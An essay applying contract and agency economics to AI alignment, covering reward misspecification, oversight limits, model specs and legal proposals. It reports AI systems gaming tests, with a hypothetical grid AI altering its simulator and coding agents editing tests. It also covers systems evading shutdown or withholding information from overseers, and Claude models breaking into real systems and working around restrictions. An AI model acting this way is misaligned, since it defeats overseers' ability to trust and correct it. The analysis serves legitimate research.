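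Design flaws in the Big Dig, a highway project in Boston, forced the parties to renegotiate in more than 3,200 cases, which added $1.1 billion in unplanned construction costs. At Berlin's new airport, the design made several escalators two feet too short. The construction company pointed this out only after it had won the contract, and asked for a large price increase to fix it. The airport refused and had to add three steps to reach the floor. Herweg and Schmidt acknowledge that such evidence is mostly anecdotal, because no contractor will admit to hiding a flaw on purpose.

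Hiding flaws can do harm even when the parties later agree on a repair, because late repairs cost more than early ones. A builder with higher costs may also win the contract by bidding low in the hope of profiting from the flaw. If the builder who saw the flaw loses the auction, the flaw may not get fixed in time.

Herweg and Schmidt propose asking all the builders to report flaws to an independent arbitrator before the auction. If only one builder reports a flaw, the buyer pays that builder the profit they could have made by hiding the flaw, winning the contract and then renegotiating. If two builders report the same flaw, neither gets anything for it. The buyer then corrects the design and holds an auction in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid.

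Suppose a flaw would cost the buyer 100 if nobody fixed it. An early repair is free, and a late one costs 40. A late repair therefore creates a gain of 60, and if the parties split it equally, the builder makes 30. The arbitrator sets a reward of 30 for a builder who is the only one to report the flaw, so no builder gains by hiding it. If another builder will report it, hiding it earns nothing, so the buyer doesn't need to pay for a second report.

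The buyer does not need a list of possible flaws, but the arbitrator must be able to recognise a flaw once someone points it out and estimate the cost of fixing it late. Francetich and Schipper note that parties to real construction contracts often disagree about such things even afterwards. The basic scheme also assumes that builders notice flaws without looking for them. If searching takes effort, the buyer has to pay more.

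### Pooling what several agents know

Pram and Schipper wanted a scheme that would also work when the agents' own costs or values change as they learn more. Suppose one contractor prices two items at 23 and 41 and bids 64 for a project. Another prices a different pair of items and bids 67. Together they have listed three items, all of which the project needs, so neither bid covers the whole job.

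In Pram and Schipper's scheme, a mediator collects the detailed bids, combines the items and sends the full list back to everyone. Each contractor then prices any items missing from its own bid. The first contractor adds 16 for the third item, which brings its bid to 80. The process repeats until nobody has anything to add, which takes at most three rounds if everyone reports honestly. The mediator then chooses the option with the greatest total benefit.

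An ordinary auction gives people no reason to share what they know in this way. Suppose two people bid for an object, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. The first bidder values it at 2. The second values it at 1, but would value it at 3 after learning of a use that only the first knows about. If the first bidder keeps quiet, they win, pay 1 and gain 1. If they mention the use, the second bidder wins and the first gains nothing.

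Pram and Schipper therefore add a reward for an agent who alone is first to reach the final, combined level of awareness. In this example, the second bidder wins, pays the usual price of 2, and pays the first bidder 1. The first bidder gains 1 whether or not it speaks up, so it no longer has a reason to keep quiet. When there are more agents, the others share the cost of the reward. In the project example, neither contractor knew of all three items at the start, so neither receives a reward.

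The agents, who can include the buyer, pay the reward to one another, so the mediator needs no extra money for it. If the other payments are chosen suitably, the scheme never runs a deficit. Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen contingencies do not justify deficits.

The scheme requires agents who can make payments and whose values do not depend on one another's private information, except through what they learn about new possibilities. The mediator cannot say in advance what it will choose in situations it has not thought of, but it can promise to make the most efficient choice once it has heard the reports. Pram and Schipper argue that a court could check afterwards that it did.

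Agents may still be unwilling to take part, because anyone who joins may later have to help pay for another agent's disclosure. An agent who suspects that others know more may therefore stay away. Pram and Schipper solve this problem for procurement by making the buyer pay the whole reward, so that no seller loses by taking part.

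## Which assumptions fail when the agent is far more capable than the principal?

Engineers and agencies usually know more than the people who hire them, but rarely so much more that nobody could check their work or replace them. With an AI system, the difference in knowledge could be much larger. Suppose the council gives control of the dam to a system that understands rivers far better than anyone in the town. Some of the council's safeguards would fail even if the system had exactly the same aims as the council, while others would fail only if its aims were different.

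An AI system gets its aims from training, in which its designers score its behaviour with a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts have gaps with reasons a reward function may be wrong.

| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function is wrong |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every contingency | The designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
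| Nobody can describe or verify a condition | Nobody knows how to make a system learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties leave a gap for a third party to fill | The designers do the same |
| A party gains by keeping quiet | The designers hide information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its reward |

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that errors in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. It argues that designers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

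The comparison with human agents is limited because conflicts with the principal arise differently. Human agents have their own wants, so a contract has to give them reasons to serve someone else. An AI system gets its goal from its designers, but it pursues the reward as written, so a conflict arises wherever that reward differs from what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it does well by its stated reward at people's expense, as the boat-racing system did. A "strongly strategic" system might also rewrite its reward, manipulate people or evade shutdown. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered their advice about such systems speculative.

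### Testing the safeguards

Ownership gave the miller and the merchant bargaining power because an owner could withhold the mill. If the council owns the dam but only the AI system can run it, locking the system out would leave no one to work the gates. The council could reduce this dependence by keeping trained staff. It would have a worse problem if the system could get back in after a lockout, but a system that shared the council's aims would have little reason to try.

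Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply the theory of ownership to the design of rewards. Economists sometimes advise a principal to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the full results of every decision. The equivalent for an AI system is a broader reward. Designers could reward a system that tags photographs for a social network according to the network's size, revenue and publicity as well as the accuracy of the tags, which would give it a reason to avoid offensive mistakes that nobody had listed. Because this approach changes the system's aims, it doesn't depend on anyone's power to exclude the system. However, revenue and publicity are still imperfect measures of what people want.

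A council that knows nothing about rivers can keep the right to approve every release and still have no real control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this does limited harm because the agent's favourite proposal is good for the council on average. Suppose instead that the favourite would leave the council 50 worse off. It should then refuse every proposal and get zero, but first it has to find out that the agent's aims conflict with its own.

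Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system's behaviour can depend on what it believes people know, and that a strongly strategic system may have a reason to withhold the information people would need to overrule it. They suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could reveal its aims, because a system that disagrees with people loses more by accepting their choices. But a system could learn to ask only about decisions where it agrees with them.

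Fines deter an agent only if it has something to lose and inspectors can catch it cheating. If a contractor can lose at most 100, and inspectors catch a tenth of all cheating, the expected fine is at most 10, so it deters only cheating that would gain less than that. A more skilful cheat is caught less often, and an AI system may own nothing that a court could take. A court can still fine the company that runs the system, which gives the company a reason to supervise it better, but this helps only if someone there is able to. Designers can also lower the system's score in training, but only for behaviour they detect.

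Changing the instructions can also be difficult. When people renegotiate a contract, the old contract sets the terms, and the principal may have to pay the agent to give it up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers might have to "buy out" a strongly strategic system before it would accept a new reward, and they recommend designing the first reward with this in mind. Leaving the system uncertain about what people want may also help, because it would then have a reason to value corrections.

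Courts that apply a standard such as "due care" already have trouble judging human experts. If nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning, calling other experts as witnesses won't help, even if the system's aims are perfect. The system could also act so fast that it makes thousands of decisions, some of them irreversible, before the first ruling.

A list of forbidden actions gets weaker as the agent discovers options that the council has never considered. A list of permitted actions avoids this problem, but the council still has to understand what each action could do. Both lists fail if the agent can ignore them or control the evidence of whether it has obeyed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on keeping outages low and passing simulated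 safety tests. Most outages come from automatic shutdowns that protect the grid, so the system loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. The paper compares this to recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests used to measure their performance.

Fire-alarm oversight works only if people notice the harm and staff can investigate it. Staff with time for 50 checks a year could look at every complaint about the agency that made 1,000 decisions a year. An AI system that made a million decisions a year, with the same rates of error and complaint, would produce 40,000 complaints. Fifty checks would find about ten of the 10,000 bad decisions, even if the system hid nothing. The council could use other AI systems to sort the complaints, but it would need some way to check those systems too.

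### What the objective leaves out

If a school paid teachers according to test scores, they would spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can therefore be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to AI, where strongly rewarding the measurable part of a task can worsen performance on the rest.

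In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such damage outweighs the benefit. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is better, but all of them compete for limited resources, so eventually the system can increase one only by reducing another. The system keeps improving the features in its objective as far as it can.

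Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is A + B + C + D, and limited attention and screen space require that

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The designers put only A and B in the objective because the others are harder to measure. Suppose A and B start at 1, C and D start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero.

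| A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what people want, because revenue and engagement are scarce while diversity and well-being are plentiful. Once all four reach 5, further gains in the objective do more harm than good, but the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero.

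Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the process settles down, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because the system could otherwise trade away more of it for a feature its objective includes. The resulting loss can still be small, and in the example people lose only about a tenth of the value they started with. But the loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can produce the first condition, as when each extra unit of revenue adds less value or uses up more resources than the last.

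The theorem therefore gives little reason to worry when an objective omits something trivial or something that cannot get much worse, but more reason when it omits the safety of a town below a dam.

In this model, the flaw is in the objective, and the system's capability determines how far and how fast it moves. Suppose the designers review the objective once a month. A system that raises A and B by 1 a month takes four months to reach 5, and the designers can stop it there, when the total is 20. A system that raises them by 6 a month reaches 7 by the first review, and the total is back to 16.

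Regular reviews can guarantee improvement if, at each one, the designers choose the features that add the most value for the resources they use. The system must also waste nothing and not move too far before the next review. If it might waste resources, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that reviews can lead to the best possible outcome if the system holds every unmentioned feature constant between reviews. This is hard to ask for when there are many such features and nobody knows them all. The designers must also keep the power to change the objective, which a strongly strategic system might resist.

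Marklund and colleagues reach a bleaker conclusion about fixed objectives that reward outcomes. In the simplest version of their model, suppose only one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The designers don't know which outcomes will be achievable, so they must describe enough acceptable ones to cover many situations. To get an acceptable outcome even half the time, the objective must contain about 4 million bits of information about what people want. A system that acts at random is safer than a highly skilled one with a poor objective, because the random system lacks the competence to bring about anything extreme.

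Four million bits is only half a megabyte, so those numbers alone would not make a safe objective impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a real case might involve terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The simple model assumes that knowing whether one outcome is acceptable reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, a suitably limited system can do some good even when its objective contains very little information. Limiting capability is therefore a safeguard in itself, although it gives up some of what a more capable system could achieve.

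### Does greater skill help or hurt?

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a principal should consider before delegating: the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, the match between its aims and the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options available to it.

In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so she does better to open it. She could instead let Bob decide. Before deciding, Bob learns one of the three values that is not in the box, but an opened box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to her, with equal chances. In the second row of the table, Bob can look inside the box instead.

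| What Bob can see | Alice's average if Bob shares her aims | Alice's average if his aims differ |
|---|---|---|
| One value that is not in the box | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| The value in the box | 3.67 | 3.67 |

With the weaker information, Alice should delegate only if Bob shares her aims. With full information, she should delegate whether or not he does, assuming he opens the box when he is indifferent. Their aims conflict as much as before, but the conflict no longer changes any of his decisions, so better knowledge can make a misaligned agent more useful.

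Bob can only open the box or leave it shut here. Herrmann and colleagues also consider a Bob who shares Alice's beliefs and aims but has access to more boxes. Alice has access to three, while Bob has access to those and two more that never lose money. Alice would average 0.67 by herself and 1.9 by delegating, so she could pay Bob a fee of up to 1.23 and still do at least as well on average as she would alone.

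Bob's greater reach can also hurt her. Suppose the Bob who can see inside the box sometimes finds another option that benefits him and leaves her 400 worse off. If the chance of this is above about 0.4 per cent, she does better to decide for herself. To know whether to delegate, she would need a good estimate of the probability of a rare event she may never have thought of.

A principal can thus reasonably delegate one kind of task to an agent whose aims differ from its own, but delegating every possible decision requires much more. Under the assumptions of Herrmann and colleagues, this is reasonable only if the principal could learn exactly what the agent believes and wants, and the agent would then share every clear preference the principal had between two actions. Their theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility, which real AI systems may not do. They argue that less transparent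 reasoning would make the problem harder.

This gives the council a reason to let an AI system choose water releases within a range before letting it redesign the dam or run the town's finances. The council may be able to estimate how the system behaves on a thousand ordinary releases, but that record is weak evidence of what the system would do with options it has never had.

### The case that smarter agents are not the problem

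The economist Robin Hanson doubts that greater intelligence makes agents more dangerous. His Overcoming Bias post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* replies to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems become so good at pursuing easily measured goals that people gradually lose control of their institutions. Companies would manipulate customers to raise profits, for example, and police forces would reduce complaints without making anyone safer. Some systems would also seek influence for its own sake.

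An agent who knows things the principal can't see may earn more than it would take to hire them, an excess economists call an agency rent. The principal may also get less useful work than a perfect agent would provide. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the activity. If the principal loses 20 when an agent produces 100, they might lose 40 when an agent produces 200, leaving them 160 instead of 80. Christiano's disaster would require the losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people ended up worse off than before.

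Hanson finds no support in a very large body of research for the claim that agency is harder when agents are smarter. Economists have found that it is harder when actions are hidden, results are noisy, or agents are unusual or can easily coordinate. Their models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, and the resulting losses are modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to manage a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with a more capable adviser. Hanson argues that anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why.

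The example of Bob and the box supports part of this argument, since better information made him more useful. But some of Hanson's own conditions may describe advanced AI well. Its reasoning can be hard to observe, and copies of one system might coordinate easily.

Perfect reasoning in an economic model is also a narrow ability. The agent usually chooses from a short list of actions known to the principal, such as working hard or slacking, and can't invent new ones. And if every agent already reasons perfectly, economists can't use the model to study what happens as agents become smarter.

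In models of unawareness, the agent knows of options that the principal has overlooked, and some of these models produce modest losses. When the engineer hid the middle-sized pumps, for example, the council's loss rose by only 8 per cent. But the worst any pump could do was provide the wrong amount of power. If one of the unknown options could destroy the dam, the loss in the same kind of model could be enormous. Such models help to explain when an agent will conceal something and how a principal can encourage disclosure. They cannot be used to find out whether an AI system will have a catastrophic option, because the modeller has to decide that at the start.

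*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) was written with AI in mind, but it assumes that the principal knows how the world works and the agent is mistaken about it. In its simulations, the principal offers higher payments than it would if they shared the same beliefs. It still pays less, and is better off, because the events that trigger payment happen less often than the agent expects. An AI system with a more accurate picture than its principal might gain from the principal's mistakes in the same way, though the model does not cover that case.

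Most models of agency also assume that a court will enforce the contract. In 1483, Edward V became king of England at the age of twelve. Within three months, the uncle who was supposed to protect him took the throne as Richard III, and no court was strong enough to stop him. Adult rulers have lost their thrones to advisers too, so the story does not prove that the king's age was the cause. Agency rents don't measure this kind of loss, because Richard took the kingdom rather than overcharging for his services as protector.

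Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention contracts that people enforce without a court, by damaging a cheat's reputation or ending a valuable relationship. But these methods work only if the agent still needs other people's cooperation, and an AI system that could overpower a court might not need it.

Agency theory therefore provides little evidence for or against a catastrophe. Hanson is right that it does not predict one, but most of its models exclude the conditions that would make one possible. The theory is more useful for estimating everyday losses while enforcement still works, such as the extra cost when an AI purchasing agent favours an expensive supplier.

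Hanson also thought it was too early to work on these problems, because nobody yet knew what powerful AI would look like. That objection is much weaker now. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes agents that already navigate the internet independently and serve as assistants and virtual coworkers, and analyses them using agency law and economics.

### Work that people can check without understanding it

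On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

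Nobody could have read that much in a day, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had carefully vetted. Dozens of people compiled the new code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

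Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that another set of checks, covering all 175,187 files, found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. People had only started to work out why the completed, machine-checked proof succeeds.

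The gap in ability did little harm here because mathematicians had stated exactly what they wanted before the work began, which gave them something close to a complete contract for this one task. They also controlled the checking programs, which took far less effort to run than finding the proof, so they could easily have rejected a wrong proof. Claude's aims hardly mattered either, since a proof that passes is correct whatever the motive behind it. However, the checks could only establish that the statement is true, and Torres points out that explaining why is a separate matter.

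According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business uses the Lean language to verify Cedar, which sets out who may access what. Its engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove that the model has certain security properties, and then test whether the real software behaves like the model. They still need the tests because the proof covers only the model.

The council could ask for a proof that the dam's software will never order a release above 90 cubic metres a second. It could accept the proof without understanding it if it trusted the checker, and if the AI system could not alter either the checker or the software afterwards. But someone would still have to know whether the gates respond correctly to the software, and whether 90 cubic metres a second is a safe limit for the houses downstream.

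## Can an AI be trusted to fill the gaps by judgment?

A proof checker helps only when people can state exactly what they want. When instructions leave something out, the agent has to infer what is missing, which people do so often that they hardly notice.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the point with a robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. Later, a vase of water appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker paid per box, under a contract that also covered only the boxes, would walk round the vase.

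Law and custom add implied terms to the worker's written contract, and both sides count on them when they sign. The owner expects the worker to take reasonable care, and the worker expects not to have to finish the job if the owner locks the door. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad name with other employers or just feel ashamed.

Designers could add a penalty for broken vases, or for any change to the room that isn't part of the task, but the right penalty depends on the circumstances. Nobody may care about a vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but the patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred and they believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They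 propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and assign those actions a lower value.

The robot could choose whether to go round the vase without its designers having listed each case in advance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the designers set the penalty for a wrongful breakage at 10 and that going round the vase carries a delay penalty of 0.2. If the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that people would condemn the breakage, going straight on has an expected penalty of 9, so it goes round. When trauma patients are waiting, the chance might fall to 1 per cent and the delay penalty might rise to 5. The robot then goes straight on, because the expected penalty for doing so is only 0.1.

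The system needs to predict how people would judge an act if they knew all about it. If it predicts punishment instead, it can lower the punishment it expects by breaking the vase when nobody is looking. The method also needs a community that has a view on the act. Custom gives plenty of guidance about vases but very little about an alga that nobody has seen before. When people can't tell what custom requires, they can go to lawyers and courts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether robots would need legal institutions of their own.

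### What developers write down

In 2018, teaching a machine to read human norms was a research programme. Language models have since learned a great deal about those norms from their training text, and developers now rely on that knowledge. Several developers publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write one.

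Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is mostly a standard. Anthropic wants Claude to rely on good values and judgment in most situations, but it also sets a few "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do, such as helping to make biological weapons. It compares Claude to a senior professional, whom people trust to use judgment instead of a checklist. Judgment can adapt to situations nobody anticipated, whereas a rule can defeat its own purpose if the model follows it rigidly. Anthropic also explains the reasons for its instructions, because it thinks a model has to understand those reasons to apply the instructions well in new situations.

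Anthropic accepts that a model that relies on judgment is harder to predict, understand and test. It therefore considers rules most useful when mistakes would be severe, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. For example, a user who wants help with a weapon has no reason to keep arguing with a model that always refuses such requests. If the model instead weighed each argument on its merits, and each had a 1 per cent chance of persuading it, a user who made 200 independent attempts would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

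These reasons differ from Kaplow's. His cost comparison favoured rules for acts that happen often, whereas Anthropic's hard constraints cover acts that it hopes will never happen. A rule for a rare act can still be worth writing if one mistake would be a disaster and the lawmaker already knows what the rule should be.

OpenAI relies more on written rules. Its Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with the company's own above those of developers and users. A small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, sits at the top, and neither developers nor users can override them. A larger set of defaults below them applies when nobody has asked for anything different. Users can change some defaults, such as tone, implicitly, but can change others, such as truthfulness, only by explicit instruction.

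OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) considers whether a capable enough model could work out how to behave from an instruction to be "helpful and safe". OpenAI agrees that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively, but argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which value should take priority when people disagree. A model with only that instruction would make every such decision itself, and people would have no detailed text to debate. OpenAI also thinks that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

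In October 2026, OpenAI put more emphasis on judgment. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, but must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. The new text is organised around five values. One of them, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), such as those that lead the worker to walk round the vase.

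OpenAI also limits how far a model may go in guessing what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. If the model expects the user to regret sending it, the model can say so. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user might decide later as a decision the user has made.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI explains that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then act differently in situations that training didn't cover. People most need the model's judgment in those situations.

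### Borrowing from the law

Legal systems have long dealt with commands that don't cover the case at hand, and several proposals for AI draw on that experience. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their principals order them to. An employee ordered to commit a crime may refuse out of guilt or fear of prison, but an AI agent without those motives could carry out any criminal order it received.

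The law also supplies missing terms that neither the principal nor the developer wrote. Legislators enacted these terms, and courts have publicly explained many of them. For example, a worker hired to carry boxes doesn't need a contract clause to know that stealing them is forbidden. But plenty of harmful conduct is legal, and much of the law consists of standards, such as reasonable care, that an agent has to interpret in order to obey.

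Luxi He and colleagues studied that difficulty in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers often use one model to grade another against written principles, so the second model learns whatever reading the first one adopts. The team compared how a panel of models applied the same principles to 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Rewriting the principles that divided the panel, as an agency might revise an unclear regulation, made its judgements significantly more consistent. So did keeping the original wording and giving the panel instructions on how to interpret it, similar to the canons that judges use to read statutes.

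Consistency makes a model easier to predict, but the panel can agree and still be wrong. Everyone would read the council's 25-metre rule the same way and let the alga spread. Rewriting a principle until nobody disagrees about it tends to turn it from a standard into that kind of rule.

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expect machines to make this trade-off unnecessary. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they predicted that lawmakers would state only a general aim and that machines would turn it into a specific command, or "microdirective", for each situation. Suppose the council enacts "run the dam with due care". A machine that has analysed data from thousands of dams then issues a command to the engineer to release 22 cubic metres a second from three o'clock until nine. The council has enacted a standard, because it has settled no details, but the engineer follows a rule, because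 the command is clear before anyone touches the gates.

The prediction depends on machines becoming good at forecasting results and communicating instantly with the people who have to obey. It is plausible for a subject like speed limits, where machines can learn from millions of similar journeys, but less so for a new alga, on which there are no data. Someone also has to specify how the machine should weigh clean water against stored water, or the machine will set that weighting itself.

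In Casey and Niblett's account, one party issues the command and another obeys it. If the council lets an AI system operate the gates, the system does both. It turns "due care" into 22 cubic metres a second and opens the gates, and nobody else sees the command before it takes effect.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system fill gaps by asking what the people affected would agree to. The idea comes from contractualism, the view that people with different values can find out what to do by working out what they would accept in a fair negotiation. One measure of how good an agreement is, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, is the product of each party's gains from it.

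| Schedule | Town's gain | Farmer's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at night | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Release over two days | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

The first schedule has the larger sum, but the second has the larger product because it divides the gains more evenly.

Real negotiation takes time, and so does simulating one. Levine and colleagues therefore want the system to choose among several methods, including a stored rule, a simulated bargain and an actual discussion with the people involved. It should pick the method m with the highest value of

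expected product of the gains − cost of using m.

Suppose simulating a bargain would produce a schedule worth 20 at a cost of 4, for a net value of 16, while applying a stored rule costs only 1. If the rule would produce a schedule worth 14, its net value is 13, so the system should run the simulation. On an ordinary day, when the rule would produce a schedule worth 19, its net value is 18, so the system should follow the rule.

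This explains why a sensible agent would use both rules and judgment. But the system supplies everyone's preferences in the simulated bargain and estimates whether the bargain is worth simulating. If it has misunderstood the farmer, the farmer will suffer from an agreement they never made. Levine and colleagues think actual bargaining is particularly important in new situations that affect several parties and need a definite agreement.

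Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would take more of the decision away from the agent. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) uses a public registry to link each AI agent to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. That party approves contracts containing clauses that software can apply. Before the agent can carry out an action, a separate checkpoint compares it with the clauses and may allow it, block it, forward it or refer it to the responsible party. Blycha and colleagues compare that party to an investor who sets buying and selling prices in advance. A computer makes the trades later, but people can fairly treat them as the investor's own.

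The clauses still have gaps. Suppose a company lets an agent run its online shop, with a limit on the value of each deal and a list of approved trading partners. The agent could obey both clauses and still set prices that mislead customers. Blycha and colleagues propose pairing such clauses with a standard in ordinary language, such as a ban on misleading prices. Another AI system would judge whether each action met the standard, and the checkpoint would refer doubtful ones to a person. The researchers don't yet know how much these safeguards would reduce unlawful acts, but they plan to measure this in simulations.

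### When models met a gap

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models' instructions did not cover this contingency. The models saw signs that the systems were real but discounted them and carried on. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

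A person in the same position might also have believed the testers at first, so part of the fault lies with the people who set up the tests. But the possible harm from continuing was much greater than the benefit of finishing a test. Suppose finishing is worth 1 and breaking into a real company's system does harm of 1,000. An agent that is 98 per cent sure it is in a simulation should still stop, because the expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is far more than the benefit of 1. With these invented numbers, it would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure to justify continuing.

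The models may have known that breaking into a real company's computers is wrong. If so, they knew the implied term but failed to recognise that it applied. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal focuses on learning what a community condemns, and that knowledge is of little use to a robot that has wrongly concluded that the vase isn't real.

In October, Anthropic reported a different kind of failure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken actions on real websites that nobody intended, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. A human worker usually understands that a restriction also rules out workarounds, but the models seem to have treated it as part of the problem to solve. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

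Both reports describe failures, so they can't show how often models fill gaps well. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, although its findings were unfavourable to them. The reports do show that a model can be given a long written account of good judgment and still make mistakes that most employees would avoid.

OpenAI's October update includes rules on both points. Its models should not get around a restriction indirectly or by delegating the work to another agent. They should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that this rule mentions only side effects. The wording could matter because in a cybersecurity test, breaking into a system may be the task itself rather than a side effect. The exception could matter too, because the testers had told the Claude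 models that they were in a simulation.

### A judge in its own case

Legal systems generally don't let people judge their own cases. An AI agent comes close to doing so when it decides what "due care" requires and then acts on its decision. If it is biased, it can read the standard in its own favour, and if it is mistaken, it may have no way to find out. A surgeon also decides what due care requires in the middle of an operation, but other surgeons can review the decision later, and the surgeon knows they might.

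Precedents could narrow the agent's freedom. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution together with the case law that interprets it, and the document includes worked examples of good and bad answers. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* mentions the definitions, examples and ranking of priorities that help readers interpret Claude's constitution. Anyone who thinks a model has misread its instructions can cite such a passage, which they couldn't do if the model had only been told to be good.

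A precedent is most useful when it settles a question that could have gone either way. Cardozo's opinion in Pokora's case helped later courts because it dealt with a driver who had looked and listened but could not see. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case. Even with good precedents, the agent must decide which one its case resembles. The models in the September incidents could have had one precedent for simulations and another for real companies and still chosen the wrong one.

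An outside adjudicator can correct that kind of mistake. Courts already judge the companies that use AI. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian decision in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. But such cases decide what the company should have done, which may not help a model interpret its instructions next time.

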